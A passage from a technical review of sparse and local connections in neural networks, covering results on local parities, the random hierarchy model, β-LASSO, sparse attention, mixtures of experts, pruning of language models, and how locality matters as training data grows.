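### Local parities

In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) use parity to show that local connections can make training easier as well as reduce the data needed. In their task, the label is an unknown function of $k$ consecutive bits out of $d$, and the position of those bits is also unknown. When $k$ is about $\log d$, gradient descent on a convolutional network with one hidden layer learns every such target with a number of filters, steps and examples polynomial in $d$.

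The proof starts with random filters whose weights are $\pm1/k$ and whose biases are $1/k-1$. With ReLU, such a filter responds only if all $k$ bits in its patch match the signs of its weights. There are $2^k$ possible patterns, so with somewhat more than $2^k$ filters, several filters detect each pattern. For $k=10$, about 81,000 filters are enough with 95% probability. The output layer has a separate weight for every filter at every position, so it only has to learn which label goes with each detector at the right position. This is a linear problem that gradient descent can solve, and the filters hardly need to change.

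The full guarantee is much more demanding, requiring trillions of filters for 1,024 bits and an error of 0.1 if the constants are set to one.

The initial weights of a fully connected network have the same distribution however the inputs are ordered, so a parity of consecutive bits is as hard for it to learn as a parity of scattered ones. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the initial gradient is negligible for $k$ of order $\log d$, unless the number of units grows faster than any power of $d$. They conclude that training gets stuck at initialization, although the theorem only bounds the first gradient.

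The advantage in this task comes from locality rather than weight sharing, since the proof also holds when every position has its own filters.

However, the designer must know the order of the bits. If the order is unknown, the task becomes learning a function of any $k$ inputs out of $d$, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known when $k$ is about $\log d$. Searching for a better architecture can't avoid this difficulty. The rearranging algorithm of Alexander and colleagues wouldn't help with random bits either, because they are independent and so have no correlations for it to use.

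In the experiments, the inputs were rows of handwritten digits, and the label was the parity of the middle three. Convolutional and locally connected networks learned the task for every length tested, and the locally connected ones did better. Fully connected networks got worse as the rows got longer and were at chance with 19 digits. When the label instead depended on the first, middle and last digits, fully connected networks did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones.

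### The random hierarchy model

In a parity, no small group of inputs says anything about the label. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, study hierarchical targets where small groups do. Their random hierarchy model generates each input from its label:

1. Choose one of $n_c$ classes as the label.
2. Replace the label with a group of $s$ high-level features. Each class has $m$ such groups, and the model picks one at random.
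3. Replace each of these features with one of its own $m$ groups of $s$ lower-level features.
4. Continue until there are $L$ levels. The features at the lowest level are the input, which has $d=s^L$ entries.

Groups that can replace the same feature are called synonyms. They are chosen at random from a vocabulary of $v$ features per level when the task is set up, and then stay fixed. No group belongs to two features, so the input determines the label. The target is a tree of functions with $s$ inputs each, but it is not smooth, because changing a single entry can change the label.

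Two-layer fully connected networks learned the task only when trained on a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs, whose number grows exponentially with $d$. Convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers needed about

$$n_c\,m^L$$

examples to bring the error below a tenth of the chance level. Since $m^L=d^{\ln m/\ln s}$, this is only a power of $d$. For $s=2$, $L=3$ and $m=v=n_c=8$, there are 16.8 million possible inputs, and the formula gives 4,096 examples.

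Deep fully connected networks showed similar behaviour, so avoiding exponential growth for these targets depends on depth and doesn't require connections that match the tree.

One could find synonyms from their correlations with the label, by counting how often each group of $s$ neighbouring entries occurs at a given position in each class. Within each class, synonyms occur equally often, because the label depends on them only through the feature they replace. Groups that are not synonyms usually differ in frequency, because the random rules make some groups more common in some classes.

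In the example, the rules give $8^3=512$ ways to produce a pair at a given position from a given class. There are $mv=64$ possible pairs, so each arises in 8 ways on average. This number varies by about $\sqrt8$ from pair to pair, or 35%, and this variation is the signal. With $n$ examples, each combination of pair and class occurs about $n/512$ times, which gives a relative random error of $\sqrt{512/n}$. The error is as small as the signal once $n$ reaches 4,096. In general, the two are equal at

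$$n=n_c\,m^L,$$

which matches the number of examples that deep networks needed.

Once a network treats synonyms alike, it can in effect replace each group with a single feature. The input is then $s$ times shorter and the hierarchy has one fewer level, so the next level needs less data than the first. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed that the second layer stops distinguishing between synonyms at about the number of examples the network needs to learn the task.

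When the rules made every group equally common in every class, deep convolutional networks stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. With two classes, two features and two synonyms, this version of the task is parity. Even deep networks whose connections matched the tree needed exponentially many examples in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move during training.

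For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that three levels with 5 to 15 synonyms would require about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. They chose plausible values for the number of levels and synonyms instead of measuring them, so this is weak evidence that images resemble the model. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) notes that the model uses the same tree for every input, whereas the tree could vary in natural data, and that some effects of context don't fit a tree.

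### What proofs about gradient descent require

The signal calculation shows when the data reveal the lowest level, but not that training a deep network succeeds. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, prove that it can. A convolutional network with $L$ layers learns the model from

$$O\big(m^{(1+o(1))L}\big)$$

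examples, where $o(1)$ stands for a term that tends to zero. The width and the number of gradient steps are polynomial. The training data contain only inputs and labels, without the intermediate features.

The proof requires a specific network and training procedure. The designer must know $s$ so that each filter covers exactly one group. Each layer applies a fixed nonlinear map to the group, then a trainable matrix, and scales the result so that its entries add up to 1. Training fits the layers one at a time, although layers are usually trained together. The rules of the hierarchy must also be nondegenerate and meet other conditions.

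Ren and colleagues informally describe three conditions as sufficient, though not necessary, for training one layer at a time to work. First, the label correlates with the low-level features; otherwise, the first layer would have nothing to learn from. Second, no layer uses its capacity to fit parts of the target that belong to higher levels. Later training can't correct such errors, and they may grow from layer to layer. Third, fitting the signal produces features that the next layer can use. The network need not recover the original features exactly, as long as it treats synonyms alike.

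Their theorem covers only the deep networks in the comparison. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples is still a conjecture, based on experiments and heuristic arguments.

According to Ren and colleagues, Dandi and co-authors proposed deep hierarchical targets for every fixed depth in 2025, but proved only that training partially recovers them, and only under extra conditions. A 2026 proof for such targets covers deep networks that receive the correct intermediate results during training. This makes the problem much easier, just as a circuit is much easier to learn when the dataset includes the output of every gate.

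For smooth targets with noisy labels, Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, proves a rate for networks with far more weights than examples. If the target has smoothness $\alpha\ge1/2$ in $d$ variables, the expected squared error with $n$ examples is of order

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ can be any small positive number. This is almost the minimax rate, and the proof covers gradient descent itself instead of assuming that training finds the lowest empirical risk. Earlier work by Kohler with Krzyżak and with Drews had reached it only for $\alpha=1/2$.

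The network consists of many small parallel networks of fixed size, whose outputs are added with trainable weights. It uses the logistic activation function, and the initial weights, step size and number of steps must be chosen suitably. With so many small networks, some setting of the weights near the random starting point probably already approximates the target well. Training therefore moves the weights only a little, which keeps them bounded and limits the capacity of the networks it can reach.

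This also means the proof gives no benefit for composed targets. Kohler notes that the same rate holds if training changes only the output weights and leaves the others at their random initial values, so the inner layers don't have to learn any features. For a Lipschitz function of eight variables and a million examples, the rate gives a squared error of about 0.06, ignoring constants and $\epsilon$. The rate gives the same error if the function is a binary tree of two-input steps, although empirical risk minimisation would achieve 0.001 for such a function.

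Kohler and Krzyżak showed in 2022 that gradient descent can benefit from simpler structure in the target. For targets that are sums of functions of a few variables each, they obtained a rate that depends on the number of variables in each function instead of $d$, but they had to modify the network and add a penalty to the empirical risk.

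## Sparse connections learned from data and used in large models

Most of these proofs assume the designer chose the connections before training. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) tested whether a fully connected network can learn suitable connections from the training images.

### Learning local connections

To measure the potential gain, Neyshabur compared convolutional, locally connected and fully connected versions of two networks on CIFAR-10. The shallower network's convolutional version has one convolutional layer with 9 by 9 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. Its fully connected version has 256 million weights. The deeper network's convolutional version has eight convolutional layers. Neyshabur trained all six versions for 4,000 epochs.

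| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Locally connected | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer | 87.05% | 85.86% | 78.63% |
| Eight convolutional layers | 89.79% | 86.07% | 63.62% |

Removing locality lowered accuracy by 7 points in the shallow network and 22 in the deep one, while removing weight sharing lowered it by only 1 and 4. The shallow comparison hardly tests weight sharing, because most of that network's weights are in the later layers and sharing only reduces the total from 147 million to 138 million.

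Neyshabur then trained the shallow fully connected network with β-LASSO. At each step, this method updates every weight by gradient descent, moves it a small fixed distance towards zero, and then sets weights whose magnitude is below a threshold to exactly zero. A deleted connection can return if its gradient is large enough.

Accuracy rose from 78.63% to 85.19%, within one percentage point of the locally connected version. Without the threshold, accuracy reached only 82.45%. The first layer ended up with fewer nonzero weights than in the locally connected version. Each unit's remaining connections lay in a small neighbourhood but skipped some of its pixels. Neyshabur explains that adjacent pixels contain nearly the same information, so a unit gets more information from pixels slightly further apart.

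This doesn't contradict the proof by Li, Zhang and Arora that fully connected networks need more data, because their proof covers only training methods with rotational symmetry. Rotating a weight vector preserves the sum of its squared entries but not the sum of their absolute values, so β-LASSO lacks this symmetry. It still treats all pixels alike, and would work equally well if every image had its pixels scrambled in the same way. Neyshabur sees this as an advantage for data whose structure is unknown. But the experiment did use some knowledge of the pixel layout, because the training set also included altered copies of the images, and standard alterations such as shifts and rotations depend on that layout.

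β-LASSO learned locality but not weight sharing, and Neyshabur's generalisation bound suggests why sharing is harder to exploit. The bound depends on the number of bits needed to describe the trained network, including which weights are equal. If a network with 256 million possible weights uses 1,000 distinct values in no particular pattern, recording which value each nonzero weight takes can cost about 38 bits. Storing the weight separately would take only 16. Learned sharing therefore lowers the bound only if it follows a simple rule, such as repeating one filter across the image.

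*Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) adds a penalty that pulls weights towards common values. In a fully connected network trained on heavily augmented CIFAR-10 images, the penalty produced local patterns that recurred at different positions, much like convolution. The network was more accurate than one trained with β-LASSO in the same setting.

### Connections chosen from correlations

A designer can also use the data to choose connections before training the classifier. Li, Chen and Zhang (2018), in *Building Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks using Tree Receptive Fields*, do this for data with no spatial layout, such as word counts. They build each layer in three steps:

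1. Measure how much each pair of variables reveals about each other (their mutual information). Then link the variables into the tree with the largest total.
2. Choose centres a fixed number of links apart. For each centre, add a unit that reads all variables within a certain number of links.
3. Train these units to reconstruct the inputs from corrupted copies, then treat their outputs as the variables for the next layer.

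They also add global units connected to the whole layer below, one for every ten other units, and then train the complete network on the labels. The tree links variables only within a layer. The groups overlap, so the network itself is not a tree.

The table compares these networks with the best fully connected ones from a manual search. The score for Tox21, a dataset of toxic chemicals, is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other scores are accuracies on text classification.

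| Dataset | Fully connected | Tree receptive fields | Share of connections | Without global units | Share of connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21 | 0.801 | 0.814 | 10.3% | 0.820 | 2.3% |
| AG's News | 91.6% | 91.8% | 6.9% | 91.0% | 2.5% |
| DBPedia | 98.0% | 98.0% | 13.9% | 97.8% | 9.9% |
| Yelp | 59.1% | 59.1% | 13.9% | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| Yahoo | 71.8% | 71.4% | 10.6% | 70.4% | 5.7% |
| Sogou News | 96.1% | 96.3% | 10.1% | 96.0% | 5.4% |

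Correlations were thus enough to remove about 90% of the connections with almost no loss. On the text data, however, the global units raised accuracy by up to one point, so some useful combinations of words were not local in the tree. Pruning a trained fully connected network to a similar size gave accuracies on the text data within half a point of the method's. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require training the large network first.

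### Sparse and dense networks with equal numbers of weights

In these comparisons, the sparse network has fewer weights. Another approach is to keep the number of weights the same and spread them over more units. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) did this in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, choosing the connections at random and fixing them before training. They used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet. Its width is the number of channels in the first layer, and the other layers grow in proportion.

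| Width | Weights if dense | Accuracy if dense | Accuracy with 11.7 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 million | 68.03% | 68.03% (dense) |
| 90 | 22.8 million | 69.11% | 69.56% |
| 128 | 45.7 million | 70.22% | 70.02% |
| 181 | 90.7 million | 70.91% | 70.66% |
| 256 | 180.6 million | 71.89% | 70.53% |

At width 181, the sparse network achieved 91% of the dense network's improvement using about an eighth as many weights. At width 256, it had so few connections per unit that it fitted even the training data less well.

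The wider networks must have done better because they approximated the target better or were easier to train. Lower capacity can't explain the gain, since for a fixed pattern of connections, the VC bounds depend mainly on the numbers of weights and layers, which stayed the same.

The effect was larger in small networks. A fully connected network with five hidden units and 3,970 weights classified about 90% of MNIST digits correctly, while sparse networks with the same number of weights and 80 or 160 hidden units reached 96.3%. Golubeva and colleagues argue that the improvement can't come only from a larger set of computable functions, because widening also helped networks without a nonlinear activation function. That argument is weak, because widening also enlarges the set of functions these linear networks can compute. With five hidden units, they can only compute matrices of rank 5 or less,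 while ten outputs allow a rank of up to 10.

Their own explanation compares each network's kernel at the start of training with that of an infinitely wide dense network. Adding units brings the two kernels closer, and deleting connections moves them apart. For one hidden layer with $d$ inputs, $n$ units and a fraction $p$ of the connections, the mean squared distance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4d}\left[\frac14\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt p}-1\right)^2+\frac dn\left(1-\frac1{\pi^2}\right)\right].$$

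When the number of weights is fixed, $np$ is constant and the distance is smallest near $p=\sqrt{np/4d}$. For 784 inputs and as many weights as eight dense units, this gives about 160 units, each connected to about 5% of the inputs. The most accurate networks in the experiment had a similar width, which supports the explanation, though only for one small network on one dataset.

Golubeva and colleagues point out that current hardware and software gain nothing from zeros scattered through a matrix. In practice, a wide sparse network therefore takes about as much computation to run as a dense one of the same width, and more than a narrower dense network with the same number of weights.

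Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, attribute the benefit of extra units to reduced interference between features. A network with more features to detect than units must use each unit for several features, which is called superposition. They tested this on 32-bit inputs divided into eight groups of four, where the label is 1 if all the bits in at least one group are 1. After training a network with eight hidden units, they split each unit into two, divided its input connections between them and trained further. They also pruned a few small weights to keep the total number of weights the same. The original network reached 78.7% accuracy. Dividing the connections at random raised this to 88.7%, and keeping each group's connections together raised it to 99.4%.

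A simple count explains much of this result. Two groups of four bits can interfere in a unit that reads all eight bits. After a random split into two, each new unit reads all eight with probability of roughly $2^{-8}$. There are twice as many units, so such overlaps become about 128 times rarer. The four bits of a single group are much more likely to stay together, but with only eight original units and equal halves, about 40% of the groups have no unit that reads all four of their bits. This may be why random splitting did worse than splitting by group.

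On image data, splitting by estimated features did no better than splitting at random, and both beat the dense network. The gains were largest in narrow networks. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, a network with each of its 32 units split into four matched the accuracy of a dense network with 1.2 times as many weights. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers.

Extra units can't replace weights indefinitely. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) considers a network that must be able to output $k$ selected AND functions in any order, with the weights determining which order. In the worst case, the weights need at least on the order of $k\log k$ bits, however many units they connect.

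### Random, designed and selected patterns

If the pattern of connections is fixed before training, random connections can work as well as carefully selected ones. Golubeva and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Frankle and co-authors, in which random patterns performed as well as those chosen by more elaborate methods of pruning before training, provided that each layer kept the same share of its weights.

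With a random pattern of connections, some outputs may not depend on every input. *RadiX-Net* (Robinett and Kepner, 2019) avoids this with a regular design in which the same number of paths leads from each input to each output. With 1,024 units per layer, ten layers are enough to connect every input to every output, even if each unit reads only two others. This network has 20,480 connections, compared with about 10.5 million if it were fully connected.

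Robinett and Kepner conjecture that such networks approximate continuous functions at the same rate as dense ones when layers are added. As stated, the conjecture is vacuous because the worst-case error over all continuous functions is infinite for both kinds of network. The functions can be arbitrarily large, while the networks' outputs are bounded. The conjecture would be meaningful for a restricted class of functions, but nobody has proved such a version.

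The choice of which connections to keep matters more when the network is already trained. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) prunes Llama 2 language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, deleting between 50% and 75% of the weights in the pruned layers. The established method Wanda only selects weights to delete, while SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. The paper's method, Wisp+, changes only which weights are deleted. At 65% sparsity, it closed between 67% and 78% of the gap between Wanda and SparseGPT. The differences between the methods were small at 50% sparsity and grew as the models became sparser.

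These experiments fix the original model and the number of remaining weights, so the differences in results come from which weights are kept and any later adjustment. The pruned networks still have far more weights per unit than the few that Poggio's 2026 memo predicts. At 75% sparsity, a unit with 4,096 inputs keeps about 1,000 connections.

### Sparse attention

A transformer also has connections between positions in its input, which is a sequence of $n$ tokens, such as words or parts of words. In the attention step of each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from the others, with weights that depend on the content. Connecting every position to every other gives $n^2$ connections, and sparse attention allows only some of them.

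Sparse attention saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of free weights, because all positions already share the same weight matrices. The question for approximation is whether the network can still combine information from the whole sequence.

Yun, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough*, prove that it can under three conditions on the pattern:

- Every position reads itself.
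- Some chain of direct connections passes through all the positions, visiting each one once.
- After a fixed number of layers, every position has received information from every other, directly or through intermediate positions.

The function that turns scores into attention weights must also be able to put almost all the weight on the highest score, which softmax, the usual choice, can do. Under these conditions, sparse transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded region, with an average error as small as desired. Two attention heads (parallel attention steps) of size 1 and four hidden units per layer are enough, but the depth must be unlimited and the sequence length fixed.

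The third condition is necessary because if the first position never receives information from the second, its output can't depend on the second token. The proof uses the other two conditions to pass information along the sequence in a fixed order, but they may not be necessary.

A star pattern meets all three conditions with a number of connections proportional to $n$. One relay position attends to the whole sequence, and each other position attends only to itself, its two neighbours and the relay. For 1,024 tokens, this uses 5,116 connections instead of about a million. Any two positions can exchange information in two layers.

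The proof first divides the space of inputs into small cubes and approximates the target by a constant on each cube. The attention layers give every token a number that identifies both the token and the rest of the sequence. Finally, the feed-forward layers map each number to the correct output.

For $n$ tokens, each described by $d$ numbers, and cubes of side $\delta$, this lookup needs about $n/\delta^{dn}$ layers. With ten tokens, $d=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is 100 billion layers. The corresponding proof for full attention needs just as many, so sparsity adds little to the required depth. However, the theorem does not explain why practical transformers work with so few layers.

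Patterns that satisfy the conditions can also perform very differently. In one experiment by Yun and colleagues, a transformer had to copy a string of 127 symbols. With four attention layers, strided patterns, which combine nearby positions with regularly spaced distant ones, copied it perfectly, while a random pattern reached 95% accuracy and the star pattern 84%. Yet the star pattern was among the best at language modelling. In translation, the best strided patterns performed nearly as well as full attention.

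### Few active weights or few weights

A **mixture of experts** replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. This saves computation because each token uses only some of the weights. If a layer has 64 experts with 10 million weights each and the router selects two, each token uses 20 million weights, but all 640 million must still be stored and trained. Bounds that count free weights therefore give the layer the capacity of a large network.

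For this reason, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) classifies mixtures of experts as weight-dense. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) therefore uses "sparsity" in a different sense from studies of pruning. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) concludes that mixtures of experts can also be more memory-efficient than dense models. Each token takes less computation, so a model can train on more tokens with the same compute budget.

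*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) gets a similar effect without a router. A penalty during training makes most feed-forward units output zero for any given token, though all the weights remain in the model. Software that skips these units made training up to 24% faster.

Other studies reduce the number of weights itself. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, started with dense language models and repeatedly deleted the smallest weights during training, until between 20% and 80% were gone. The best schedule began deleting after about 25% of the training computation and stopped after about 75%. They found that the final loss follows the usual scaling law,

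$$L=\frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants, if $\bar N$ is the average number of weights over the course of training.

Suppose a model starts with 138 million prunable weights and ends with 20% of them. On the best schedule, it averages about 55 million during training. It should therefore match a dense model with 55 million such weights, even though it finishes with only 28 million. Sparse and dense models trained in matched pairs reached similar losses, including pairs with over a billion weights.

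The models in each pair were trained on the same number of tokens and with nominally the same computation, so sparsity made the finished model smaller but not more accurate. The actual computation differed because the software still multiplied by the deleted weights.

Sparse training may help more when data are limited. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) trained language models repeatedly on the same tokens. At the best level of sparsity, sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations. This agrees with the capacity theory, in which fewer weights help most when the estimation error is large. Using fewer operations does not necessarily save time, however.

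Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made their networks much sparser. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Training and running these models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as it did for dense models of comparable capability.

Part of this computation is multiplication by zeros, which Gao and colleagues suggest reducing with specialised software. Many units in the models also stopped responding to any input. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size increased its loss on the training task of predicting code. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights reduced the loss, as in the image classifiers of Golubeva and colleagues. In Gao and colleagues' models, training also determined the positions of the nonzero weights,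 which adds somewhat to capacity.

These models were designed to make their computations easier to understand. Simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, needed a part of the network about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual weights also have a recognisable function, far more than in dense models. However, Gao and colleagues think networks with scattered zeros will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. Scaling the sparse networks beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable also remains difficult.

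### Built-in locality with more data

Making a network larger does not make up for a lack of local connections if the amount of data stays the same. Neyshabur varied the size of four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, up to about a billion weights. Convolutional networks outperformed fully connected ones at every size.

Convolutional networks can lose their advantage over transformers when there is more training data. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and treats them as tokens. Every layer, including the first, can combine information from any of the patches. The network still has some built-in structure, because it applies the same weights to every patch. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) introduced this design. Its transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone. After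 pre-training on 300 million images, they needed only a quarter to half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy.

That advantage may have come from the particular convolutional networks in the comparison. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and co-authors pre-trained a newer convolutional design on about four billion images. It matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation, reaching 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. With this much data, built-in locality neither clearly helped nor hurt performance.

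Plain multilayer networks have neither patches nor shared weights. In *Scaling MLPs* (2023), Bachmann and co-authors pre-trained such networks on millions of labelled images. The networks reached 95% on CIFAR-10, well above the 85% that Neyshabur obtained without extra data, but only 58% on ImageNet, even with corrected labels that usually give higher scores. They used far less computation than the largest convolutional networks and transformers, so the gap does not show how well plain networks would do with equal computation.
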